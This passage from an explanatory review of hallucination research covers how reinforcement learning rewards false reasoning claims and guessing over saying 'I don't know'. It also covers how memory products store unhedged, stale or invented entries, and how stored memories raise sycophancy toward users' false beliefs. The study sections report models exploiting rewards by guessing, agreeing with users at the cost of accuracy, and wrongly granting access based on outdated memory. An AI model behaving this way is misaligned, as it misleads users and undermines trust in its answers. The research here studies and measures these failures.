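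The scores were generally highest for questions with few correct rollouts, as the advantage formula would suggest. Atmakuru and Goyal offer the formula only as a possible explanation, and hard questions may differ in other ways. For example, more of their correct answers may be lucky guesses that follow poor reasoning. The overall effect was about as large with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that estimates advantages differently, so it isn't specific to GRPO.

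After a second pass through the training questions, the models also still generally chose the claims about as often as they had soon after learning them. Adding a KL penalty, which developers sometimes use to keep a model close to its starting point, lowered the average score on QuALITY only from 5.66 to 5.14. The researchers tried only one strength, a commonly used one. A stronger penalty might lower the score further, but it would probably also slow the learning of right answers.

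Most of the multiple-choice questions didn't include a true answer, so a model may have chosen the false claim only as the least bad option. To test this, Atmakuru and Goyal replaced one option with "None of the above". After training on the rollout, the models chose this option 7.23 points less often. The average change was 0.07 points for the held-out questions, and for false claims from wrong rollouts, the models chose it 4 to 21 points more often. Training had made the models more likely to accept the claims it rewarded, not less likely to reject false options in general.

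Some evidence also suggests that these claims can displace correct facts. In a sample of 200 TriviaQA questions, 39 happened to include the truth among the options. After one pass through the training data, the model chose the truth 15 times, down from 27, and the false claim 14 times, up from 8. The sample is small, but it is a more direct test than the main scores of whether a false claim replaces a true answer.

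The 4.83 points come from a test in which models chose false claims from a list, so they don't measure how often models would write those claims unprompted. The probability of writing the rewarded claims in response to the original question also rose sharply and stayed higher, but nobody counted how often the models actually wrote them. The use of GPT-4.1-mini to identify false claims is a smaller worry, since a manual check of 200 TriviaQA claims confirmed 98% of its verdicts.

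It is less clear how the results apply to the largest models. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in rollouts that reached the right answer contained a false claim. On TriviaQA, this share fell from 42% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 27% for the 14-billion-parameter one, but their memorization scores were similar (3.2 and 3.6). Larger models may therefore write fewer false claims but retain each one about as strongly. Atmakuru and Goyal tested only one remedy, the KL penalty.

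### Answering questions that have no answer

Reinforcement learning can also increase hallucination without teaching a model any particular falsehood. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, guessing can raise the model's reward but never lower it, as with scores on the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on competition mathematics and then gave them problems with missing or contradictory information. In one, somebody writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, starting from an unspecified number, and erases one. The rest average 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. But there could also be 35 numbers starting from 18, in which case the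 erased number is 21.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before reinforcement learning, but only 8% afterwards. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those, the model declined 85%. It also declined 99%, instead of 9%, of unanswerable questions outside mathematics, such as where all aliens are located.

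But the same model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school-level word problems and from 57% to 50% on a set of competition problems. The smallest model hardly learned to abstain until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. The answerable test questions were all mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would score even higher than 99% on that test. The 99% therefore doesn't show that the model can recognise the limits of its factual knowledge.

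The remedy makes it worthwhile for a model to abstain when a problem has no answer. It wouldn't stop training from reinforcing a false claim in the model's reasoning, such as that Everest is in Arizona, when the final answer is right.

### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, look for the cause of hallucination in how training searches for right answers. They argue that rare successes make the updates unstable. If a share p of attempts succeeds, the standard deviation of a basic update is √((1−p)/p) times its average size, or about ten times when p is 1%. They also argue that the model has to keep trying varied answers to find a right one, which allows invented ones. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so training doesn't move it away from that answer.

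This last point is sound, and it also applies to GRPO, where eight wrong rollouts all get an advantage of zero. It explains why an existing hallucination survives but not why new ones appear. The argument about variety is less convincing because reinforcement learning can also narrow the range of a model's answers. Atmakuru and Goyal needed their held-out control partly to rule out the effects of this narrowing.

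Li and Ng support their argument by comparing existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, answered 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions truthfully, compared with 53.0% for V3. On a HaluEval task that involves picking the factual one of two answers, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%. Smaller models trained to imitate R1's reasoning did far worse on this task, and one scored 11.6%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score that low probably reflects some other failure, such as not answering in the required form. These smaller models also learned from R1's text, not from reinforcement learning of their own.

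*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar difference in long answers. Web searches supported 55.0% of DeepSeek-V3's claims but only 44.7% of R1's. The share was 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and 38.3% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the same developer.

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reinforcement learning generally reduced hallucination when developers first fine-tuned the model on examples of reasoning. Reinforcement learning without this fine-tuning increased hallucination, as did training only on another model's reasoning.

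Developers' figures are also mixed. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* notes that DeepSeek reported better results on SimpleQA for R1, while OpenAI observed more hallucination in its reasoning model o3. In OpenAI's later SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini, although both are reasoning models. Developers change many things between models, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the reward.

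### A reward for "I don't know"

Controlled experiments show more clearly what the reward does. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same models with two rewards. One gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other was the same except that it gave 0 for an abstention.

GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Under the three-level reward, that average is below zero only when the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. An abstention earns 0, so training encourages it only in that case. This matches the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with its threshold set to one half.

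The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, without any documents in the prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Two-level reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 63% |
| Three-level reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

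With the two-level reward, the model gave more right answers but stopped abstaining, so it also made more false statements. Compared with the two-level reward, the three-level reward cut wrong answers by about two thirds but lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 percentage points. If the model had withheld the same share of its answers at random, it would have answered only about 19% of all questions correctly. It therefore learned something about which questions it was likely to get wrong, although 40% of the answers it gave were still false.

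Qwen2.5-7B had a larger loss of right answers. They fell from 28.6% with the two-level reward to 18.6% with the three-level one, while wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 12.9%. When the prompt included retrieved documents, training Llama with the three-level reward raised its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and reduced its wrong ones from 54.1% to 18.8%.

Rewarding abstention still leaves the reasoning unchecked. If one rollout answers correctly and seven abstain, the correct one gets an advantage of 2.65, even if its reasoning contains false claims.

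### A reward for true claims

A biography or an explanation has no single right answer, so the verifier has to check its individual claims. Chen and colleagues used a program called VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and looks for evidence on the web. The original program took about two minutes per answer. They reduced this to less than five seconds, but needed 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone. Their reward has three parts:

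reward = supported claims / (all claims + 1) + λ × log(1 + supported claims) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The reward combines terms for precision, detail and relevance, with λ and μ as the weights on detail and relevance. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of these terms and tested it on six sets of questions, with GPT-4o as the judge.

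| Reward | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers the judge preferred to the original model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Without a reward for relevance, the model learned to fill its answers with true but unhelpful facts. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues trained their main model with rewards for both precision and relevance. This raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 68.1% overall, but only to 47.1% in biographies. Direct preference optimisation, the method Tian and colleagues used, reached 67.8% overall, but the judge preferred only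 37.8% of its answers.

The researchers used different models for checking during training and testing, but no people checked the results. VeriScore examined only the final answer, so training could still reinforce a false claim in the reasoning if the answer was well supported.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids web searches during training by using a checklist of facts and a model that scores truthfulness. It draws on verified knowledge that the original model can already express. This should reduce the risk that Lin and colleagues found in training a model to state details it hasn't learned. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two others, one with a VeriScore reward that also includes detail and relevance, and one with a yes-or-no reward based on retrieved evidence.

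Li and Ng's method compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied Wikipedia passages and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. If a rollout has a positive advantage, the method reverses the advantage's sign for any sentence that the passages contradict, so the claim about Arizona would become less probable even though the final answer was right. A supported sentence in an unsuccessful rollout would become more probable.

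They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 factual questions with such passages and 8,000 mathematics problems. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Much of the gain in mathematics may come from ordinary reinforcement learning, but the method also did better than GRPO with a reward for only the final answer.

This is the most direct remedy for the problem Atmakuru and Goyal describe, though nobody has measured whether it lowers their memorization score. It needs reliable evidence for every question, and long chains of reasoning take a lot of checking. Atmakuru and Goyal also warn that penalising every false statement could suppress the exploration that makes reasoning useful. In mathematics, for example, a wrong first attempt can lead to the solution. A developer would therefore have to discourage false claims like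 the one about Arizona while still letting the model try an idea and take it back.

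## How do false statements get into a model's memory?

Persistent memory can return a false statement to a model without the model being trained on it. In memory products such as Mem0 and LangMem, a language model condenses each conversation into short entries and revises them as new information arrives. The model can hallucinate each time it writes or revises an entry.

### One remark, four stages

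Suppose a user says, "I think my brother might be allergic to penicillin." *MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) divides a memory system into four stages, and the system can mishandle the remark at any of them.

| Stage | What happens | What can go wrong with the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A model extracts what seems worth keeping | It leaves the remark out, drops "I think", or writes that the user has the allergy |
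| Updating | A model merges the entry with older ones or replaces them | It shortens the entry to "family has allergies", or keeps it after a test rules the allergy out |
| Retrieval | A search picks entries for a new question | It misses the entry, or returns it with others that mislead the model |
| Answering | The model answers with those entries in its prompt | It misreads the entry, or invents a detail that no entry contains |

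Jiang and colleagues distinguish nine types of error across these stages. Two of the errors occur only with images, when the description of an image leaves out a visible fact or names something similar but wrong.

Rajeshkanna and Sivadhanushya's *Conversational Hallucination Drift* uses four categories: commission, omission, distortion and confabulation. Three people applied them to a system's answers to 500 questions about long chat histories. In the omission cases, the model answered that it couldn't find the information. Confabulation, which here doesn't mean filling a gap in memory, occurred even when the right answer was already in the prompt. Better retrieval could reduce the omissions but not these confabulations.

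An omission isn't a hallucination in itself. If the system never saves the brother's allergy, the assistant can still abstain when asked about it.

### Where the errors begin

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) separately scored how memory systems write entries, update them and answer questions in *HaluMem*. They generated conversations for 20 fictional users whose jobs, health, relationships and tastes change over time. The dataset contains about 30,000 exchanges, 15,000 reference facts that a system should save and 3,467 questions. GPT-4o answered the questions using the entries each system retrieved, and also scored the results.

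| System | Reference facts saved | Accuracy of entries | Assistant's false remarks saved | Updates made correctly | Answers: right / wrong / none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43% | 61% | 43% | 26% | 53 / 19 / 28% |
| Memobase | 15% | 32% | 19% | 5% | 35 / 30 / 35% |
| MemOS | 74% | 60% | 55% | 62% | 67 / 15 / 18% |
| Supermemory | 42% | 61% | 48% | 16% | 54 / 22 / 24% |
| Zep | not measurable | not measurable | not measurable | 47% | 55 / 22 / 23% |

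Most of the inaccurate entries did not match any of the benchmark's reference facts. Entries that did match one were 86 to 92% accurate. The published counts imply that the rest were only about 14% accurate for both Mem0 and MemOS. MemOS also wrote nearly 72,000 entries, almost five for every reference fact.

The fourth column shows a model's own output returning to it as fact. In these conversations, the assistant sometimes says something false about the user, and the user doesn't comment on it. In one example, the assistant says that Linda and Mark supported the user. The user replies by talking about Linda and Joseph, but the system still saves Mark as the friend. Memobase saved the fewest of these false remarks, but it also saved the fewest true facts.

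Entries went out of date far more often than the systems rewrote them wrongly. The systems missed 37% to 94% of the necessary updates, while at most about 1% of updates introduced an error. That low figure isn't very reassuring, because the systems attempted few updates. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the missed updates to the writing stage, since a system can't update a fact it never saved.

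They also conclude that early errors spread to the answers. MemOS saved the most facts, made the most correct updates and answered the most questions correctly, while Memobase came last on all three. But the systems differ in many ways, so this comparison can't show that the early errors caused the later ones.

A harder version of the test, which adds unrelated questions and mathematics to the same users' conversations, gives some idea of what missing entries do. Mem0 saved only 3% of the reference facts in this version, down from 43%. Its right answers fell from 53% to 28% and its wrong answers fell slightly, from 19% to 17%, while unanswered questions rose from 28% to 55%. Missing entries therefore mainly led Mem0 to leave questions unanswered. Even so, a larger share of the answers it did give were wrong (38%, up from 27%). Nearly a quarter of the questions are about something the user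 never mentioned, and a system with an almost empty memory can handle those well.

Six of the paper's nine authors work at MemTensor, a company that develops memory systems, and several of them also wrote the paper introducing MemOS. MemOS had the best results on most measures but was the worst at ignoring the assistant's false remarks. Independent confirmation is more important for the ranking than for the finding that all five systems missed many updates. The data seem sound, since human reviewers judged 95.7% of the items they checked to be correct.

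Jiang and colleagues looked for the source of 467 wrong answers given by a small model (4 billion weights) that reads images and text. For each one, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct version and checked whether the final answer came out right. This identified the source of 394 failures: 38% began at the answering stage, 34% at retrieval, 18% at writing and 10% at updating.

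They also planted errors in memories that had produced correct answers. As a control, they reordered the sentences of the same entries without changing any facts. After the errors were planted, 267 answers became wrong. Restoring only the missing or altered fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were due to chance or also occurred in the control, and 3 stayed wrong. This is good evidence that early errors cause later ones, at least in this system. The damage was greatest when no other entry contained the fact.

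An answer based on a false memory entry can look well supported. In one case, an entry labelled a photo of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asked for photos of frangipani, the model returned that photo and cited the entry as evidence.

### How a guess becomes a fact

A system can also distort a remark by removing the speaker's doubt. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested this on an agent that grants or denies access to computer systems. Early in a conversation, someone mentions that Alice is an administrator, and unrelated messages follow. By the time the agent decides on her requests, she is only allowed to view files.

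In one version, the same conversation later says that Alice lost her administrator rights. Mem0 and LangMem both recorded the change, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did not wrongly grant any of 16 requests. In the other version, the change happened outside the conversation. Both products kept a statement that Alice had been promoted, with no sign that it might be out of date. The agent then wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests (69%) with Mem0 and 12 of 16 (75%) with LangMem.

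Mem0 handled all of Kwon's corrections but only a quarter of the updates in HaluMem. A likely reason is that Kwon's corrections came in the same conversation as the original remark, whereas in a later session Mem0 has to find and replace an existing entry.

Kwon also gave the two products a hedged remark in five different wordings, and both turned it into a confident statement every time. Mem0 dropped the hedge in at least four of the five cases with each of four underlying models, so the problem isn't specific to one model. Zep never turned a "probably" into a plain fact in 12 attempts, but it recorded 11 of 12 rumours as fact. A simple store that saved each message word for word kept the doubt.

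To find out what the agent responds to, Kwon skipped the memory system and put different versions of the same false claim directly into the prompts of five models:

| Wording | Requests wrongly granted |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81% with every model |
| The same, attributed to a user | 47–81% |
| The same, attributed to the "system of record" | 81% with every model |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0–40% |
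| "Rumor has it" that she is | 0–40% |
| A user "thinks" that she is | 0% |
| "Recorded but never verified" | 0–1% |

The 81% figure reflects the mix of requests and doesn't measure how much the models trusted an entry. More importantly, naming a source changed the results little, while expressing doubt changed them a lot. A tendency to say yes can't alone explain the results, because all three models tested denied Alice's legitimate requests when she was an administrator but a confident entry called her a viewer.

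Four of the five models treated a claim marked "reportedly" exactly like a plain statement. In their written reasons for granting such requests, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B never mentioned the doubt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed it out in 18 of 19 cases but still granted the request. Word-for-word storage has the same weakness. It preserved the casual hedge, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on that hedge.

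Warnings attached to an entry were unreliable too. A note that nobody had verified Alice's clearance reduced wrong grants from 77% to 18% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but had no effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen2.5 72B. An instruction not to trust the entry stopped all wrong grants, but the models then referred every request to a person, even when the entry was correct. Telling the memory system to preserve doubt worked better, because it cut wrong grants based on hearsay from 45% to 10% and left confident, authoritative statements usable.

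The most effective remedy was giving the agent a second source. When it could also look up Alice's clearance in a staff directory, three models made no wrong grants and still approved the legitimate requests. Kwon designed the directory to be correct, so the result doesn't cover an outdated directory.

Kwon worked alone and used small, invented scenarios. These scenarios can show how the error arises but not how often it happens in practice. The percentages measure decisions rather than beliefs, although each wrong grant depended on a false belief about Alice. A test with budget approvals gave a similar result for confident claims, whatever source they named.

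### Traits that nobody mentioned

Some memory entries are not based on any remark. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about a fictional person, such as an occupation and a hobby. The models then did six tasks, including suggesting a birthday gift, writing a letter of recommendation and describing the person's home. Another model sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about 150 people by how well the three facts supported them.

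Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of claims were stereotypes or had no basis in the facts provided. The share was 27% for gift suggestions and 58% for descriptions of the home. These claims are faithfulness hallucinations, even if some are true. The tasks also encouraged invention, since three facts about a stranger's work and hobbies aren't enough to describe their home. When Sun and colleagues asked the same models to list what they could infer and give their evidence, the judge rejected only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences.

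An invented trait in a dating profile does lasting harm only if the system saves it. HaluMem suggests that this can happen, because the systems it tested often saved claims that only the assistant had made. Sun and colleagues also tested accumulation directly in a pilot with two people and eight rounds of conversation. Starting from three facts, GPT-5.5 ended with an average of 125 inferred traits and GPT-5.4-nano with 15. The five models that accumulated traits fastest removed at most 5% of them from one round to the next. GPT-5.5 kept the trait "urban professional lifestyle" for one person even after they described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

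These numbers overstate the problem because the models were prompted to keep earlier traits and because an inferred trait may be reasonable or even correct. The pilot is better evidence that later conversation doesn't reliably remove a bad inference.

A developer could ask the model to review its claims before saving them. This helped identify a model's less reliable texts, but the model could greatly underestimate how much it had invented. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge flagged 49%. Sun and colleagues also recommend labelling each entry as stated or inferred. Kwon's models often ignored such labels, so writing the uncertainty into the entry itself would probably be safer.

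*RGMem* (Tian, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns individual facts into a broader trait only after enough evidence accumulates, and it records exceptions separately. It answered more questions correctly than other memory systems on two benchmarks, but these don't measure how many false traits it stored. Waiting for more evidence also can't help with a fact that someone mentions only once, such as an allergy.

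Even a model that rarely makes mistakes can corrupt its memory if it updates that memory often enough. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) had agents keep notes on shared expenses over long series of messages. One agent recorded that Alice had paid €15 for Bob's sandwich, although none of the messages mentioned a sandwich. It also entered the same €18 bill twice, as "drinks" and "beers at the pub", and merged two museum visits into one.

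Shutova and colleagues don't give an error rate, but they found that the agents handled the vast majority of messages correctly. As an illustration, if each update had a 1% chance of adding, losing or duplicating an entry, 300 updates would produce at least one error 95% of the time. A single error in a set of accounts usually makes the final balance wrong, while one in a list of a user's hobbies might never matter.

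### Exact words or summaries

Condensing a conversation creates many of these errors, so a developer could save the original text and search that instead. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same search method, answering model and judge. One store held the conversation in overlapping 512-character pieces. The other held facts, events and decisions that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from the conversation, each with a short supporting quotation.

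| Questions about long conversations | Exact words | Extracted entries | Whole conversation in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo, 699 questions | 43.9% right | 28.0% right | 59.9% right |
| LongMemEval-S, 500 questions | 67.4% right | 45.4% right | 60.6% right |

A summary can change a statement's meaning by dropping a small word or phrase. If a programmer asks an assistant to "use type hints everywhere", a summary might say only that the programmer prefers type hints. This loses "everywhere", just as a summary could lose "I think" from the remark about penicillin. But lost wording explains only part of the gap. One paper attributes about 7 of 16 points in one set of control tests to the size of the stored pieces, and most of the rest to lost detail.

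The scores measure right answers, not false statements. An also found that the system with exact words was worse at abstaining when a question had no answer, so it may give more right answers without hallucinating less. Even accurate entries can mislead a model when they have little to do with the question.

Answering from exact words cost 65% more per question, because the model had to read more text. But more of the answers were right, so the cost per thousand correct answers was almost the same: $12.50, compared with $11.90 for extracted entries. Saving exact words also needs no language model, whereas condensing them takes time. In HaluMem's main test, Mem0 needed about 46 hours to process the conversations and only 42 minutes to retrieve entries.

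Summaries have an advantage when an answer depends on many scattered messages. Shutova and colleagues built tasks like this, in which an agent must settle debts, follow family relationships or keep track of people who move. If a user moves from Bali to Montreal, a search for "neighbour" can return people from both places, while well-organised notes list them separately. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, searching the original messages scored 6% on average, while an agent that kept its own notes scored 59%. The same note-taking system scored only 27% with Claude Opus 4.7, so the benefit depends heavily on the model. In a study by An, extracted entries also did far better on artificial conversations in which every planted fact fitted into one entry.

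A developer can also keep both the original messages and the entries extracted from them. In An's tests on LoCoMo, adding extracted entries to the original messages did not detectably change accuracy, while replacing the messages with entries lowered it considerably. Keeping the messages also lets people check the entries. Someone who doubts the entry about Bob's sandwich can search the conversation and find that nobody mentioned one, which they couldn't do if the system had kept only the entries.

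## Do stored memories make answers more accurate?

An accurate memory can make an answer better or worse. Suppose an assistant has correctly stored that a user's brother is allergic to penicillin. The model can look up the allergy instead of guessing when she asks which antibiotics he should avoid, but it may also bring up the allergy when she asks about her own sore throat, where it is irrelevant. An entry can also accurately record something the user wrongly believes, and the model may then repeat her mistake.

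### Looking it up instead of guessing

Researchers often test memory with LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. *ENGRAM* (2025) reports that each history is about 115,000 tokens long. Some questions ask about a detail the user mentioned once, and others about a plan that later changed. A few ask about something that never came up, and the right response is to say so.

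*Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this set and BEAM-100K, which has 400 questions about 20 long conversations. The paper compared six memory systems, which store condensed entries, with a plain search of the original messages. Qwen3-30B wrote the entries and answered the questions.

| What the model read before answering | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
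|---|---|---|
| The whole history, up to 100,000 tokens | 22.2% | 24.4% |
| Ten original messages found by a search | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| Entries from the best memory system | 64.0% | 53.9% |
| Entries from the worst memory system | 46.4% | 29.0% |

Accuracy with the whole history in the prompt seems to depend heavily on the answering model. In *MemStrata* (2026), Qwen 3.8 27B read the complete histories of LongMemEval-S and answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. The paper's memory system gave one fewer correct answer out of 500, using about a fifth as much text. The two studies also used different graders, but the 70-point gap between their scores is too large for the graders to be the main reason. A capable model apparently gains little accuracy from a memory system when the whole history fits in its prompt, although reading less text takes less computation.

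A memory system also has to retrieve the right entries. On BEAM-100K, Zhou and colleagues bypassed the search and gave the model exactly the entries that each answer depended on. With entries from two of the six systems, the model answered almost as well as it did with the original messages, so those entries had kept most of the necessary information. When the same two systems had to search for the entries, they scored 21 to 22 points lower, even with the best search setting.

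Neither study tested the model without any history. *BioMem* (2026) gives some idea of the difference history makes by sorting 325 medical questions according to how many of the necessary entries the system found. With one system, A-MEM, the model gave a perfect answer to 5% of the questions when the search found none of the entries, 57% when it found some and 89% when it found all. With two other systems, the model answered 33% and 27% correctly even when the search found none, perhaps because other entries or general medical knowledge were enough. Questions with hard-to-find entries may also be harder in other ways, which could explain part of the rise, but the rise is so steep that access to the right entry must account for much of it.

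### When the answer was never given

These percentages count right answers, so they don't show how often the model made something up. Questions without an answer are a better test of that. When Zhou and colleagues limited every method to 1,000 tokens of retrieved text, the best memory system handled 23 of the 30 such questions in LongMemEval-S correctly, compared with 21 for the best search of original messages. On BEAM-100K, the memory system scored 76%, compared with 61% for message search.

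This is one of the few places where condensed memory did better, but the evidence is weak. A difference of two questions could easily be chance, and the comparison is between the best of six memory systems and the best of only three searches. SimpleMem and HyperMem, which did best on these questions, were among the less accurate systems overall on BEAM-100K. A model that receives less relevant text may abstain more often, as Mem0 did in the harder version of HaluMem.

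A right answer can also be a lucky guess. Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with artificial device logs in *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories*. In a simple case, the log shows a device switching to channel A but may be cut off before a later switch to channel B, so the model can't know the current channel. The researchers told the model to reply "UNDETERMINED" in such cases. To make sure that a question had no determinable answer, they constructed a second complete log that led to a different answer but became identical to the first after the cut.

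Qwen3-32B gave definite answers to 196 of 203 such questions, and 87 of those answers matched the full log. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 182 definite answers, of which 85 matched. An ordinary benchmark would count the matches as correct, but they are faithfulness hallucinations that happen to be true, because the models had no adequate basis for them. Both models answered without a chain of reasoning, and logs are simpler than conversations, so the rate for a current assistant could be quite different. But the experiment shows that a higher score on a memory benchmark can come partly from guessing.

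### False, agreeable or out of place

Studies of the harm that memory does often combine outcomes that have different causes, and only some of them are hallucinations.

| Outcome | Example | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement of fact | The model gives an equation that doesn't add up | Yes |
| Agreement with a user's false belief | The user thinks that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the model says that it does | Yes, if the model states the belief as fact. Flattery or support for a questionable moral view isn't a false factual claim |
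| Irrelevant personalisation | The model brings the user's school days into an answer about headaches | Not if what it says is true. It becomes one if the model invents a connection or gives the user's traits to somebody else |

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy. With memory, a remark in one conversation can cause sycophancy in another.

### Remembering what the user got wrong

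Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues at the AI company Writer measured this in *Recalling Too Well* (2026), using the commercial memory products Mem0, MemOS and Zep. They started from 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas. For each one, language models wrote a short conversation in which a user insists on a mistaken view and an assistant politely corrects it. A model then answered the question with either the whole conversation in its prompt or only what a memory product had stored.

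The table shows how often a model switched to the user's wrong answer on questions that it had answered correctly without any context.

| Model | Science, whole conversation | Science, Mem0 | Moral, whole conversation | Moral, Mem0 | Moral, Zep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 6.1% | 41.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.0% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 40.2% | 15.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.5% | 14.4% | 6.4% | 55.3% | 21.0% |
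| Kimi K2.5 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 16.2% | 69.8% | 31.8% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 5.7% | 6.4% | 9.1% | 46.7% | 17.3% |

The paper reports a 25-fold increase in sycophancy, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to moral dilemmas. Its rate was 1.6% when it read the whole conversation and 40.2% when it used Mem0, so the figure does not compare Mem0 with having no memory. The 1.6% was also the lowest starting rate of the five models on these dilemmas. On science questions, the same model's rate little more than doubled.

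The science results are more relevant to hallucination, because a wrong answer there is a false statement. A model that endorses the wrong side of a moral dilemma may give bad advice without getting any fact wrong. In a more detailed set of runs, GPT-5.2 answered 87.9% of the science questions correctly both without context and with the whole conversation, and about 86% with each memory product. On the moral dilemmas, where random guessing would give 50%, Mem0 reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 94.8% to 55.7%.

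The main reason seems to be what the products leave out. For each moral dilemma, Mem0 returned about one short entry, which often preserved the user's view without the assistant's objection. Such an entry can accurately record what the user thinks and still mislead the model. Even when Bensal and colleagues made the assistant firmly contradict the user, the rate with Mem0 stayed at 42%. It fell to 7% when the user also admitted the mistake, which fits the idea that Mem0 records mostly the user's side.

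The way the software presents stored text also matters. Bensal and colleagues combined two kinds of text with two kinds of prompt, one a plain prompt and the other a typical prompt for memories. These are the results for the moral dilemmas:

| Text given to the model | Plain prompt | Memory prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Stored entries | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Condensing the conversation raised sycophancy with either prompt. Labelling the uncondensed conversation as memories also raised it. A model may treat the label as a cue to adapt its answer to the user.

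This tendency to follow a memory also helps when the user is right. In a version of the experiment where the user held the correct view and the assistant agreed, GPT-5.2 with Mem0 corrected 38% of the science answers it had got wrong without context. If the model starts with 88 right answers and 12 wrong ones, it would gain about five right answers from correct entries. At the 4.1% rate found when the user was wrong and the assistant agreed, it would lose about four. So on questions like these, the gains and losses would roughly cancel out if half of the users' stored beliefs were correct. But users are probably right less often about the hard questions that the model gets wrong, and the conversations in the experiment were artificial.

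### Memories in the wrong conversation

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how 18 models available in early 2026 handled a list of 4 to 16 memories. Of the 500 cases, 200 had memories from an unrelated part of the user's life, 200 had a belief or trait that shouldn't affect the answer, and 100 had memories that the answer needed. Another language model judged the answers.

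| Model | Used an irrelevant memory | Agreed without good reason | Failed to make full use of a relevant memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| Grok 4 | 86% | 100% | 5% |
| Median of all 18 | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made several models fail, then kept the ones that also made other models fail, so the figures in the first two columns don't estimate how often this happens in everyday use. They also counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers failed. A median of 53% of cases could therefore mean that anywhere from 18% to 53% of single answers failed, and 97.8% could mean anywhere from 33% to 98%.

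However, the memories did cause much of the trouble. When the researchers swapped memories between cases at random, failures involving irrelevant memories fell to between a half and a twelfth of their previous rate. Removing the memories also substantially reduced undue agreement. In a separate check, people ranked eight of the models in much the same order as the automated judge did.

Few of these failures are clearly hallucinations. In some cases of undue agreement, the user seeks confirmation of who they are, and there may be no fact to get wrong. A recurring pattern among the irrelevant memories, in which the model applies the user's attributes to another person in a similar situation, is closer to hallucination. For example, if a user with an allergy asks about a friend, the model might assume that the friend has the allergy too.

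### When a good precedent misleads

A true and relevant memory can also lead a model to reason badly and make a false statement. *MemTrapBench* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) gives the example of a game in which the player must combine numbers to make 24. The history contains a correct solution to an earlier round, which uses only basic arithmetic. The next numbers are 0, 2, 2 and 8. Without the history, the model finds 8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!), which works because 0!, the factorial of zero, is 1. With the history, it sticks to basic arithmetic and claims that 8 × (2 + 2) − 0 equals 24, when it equals 32.

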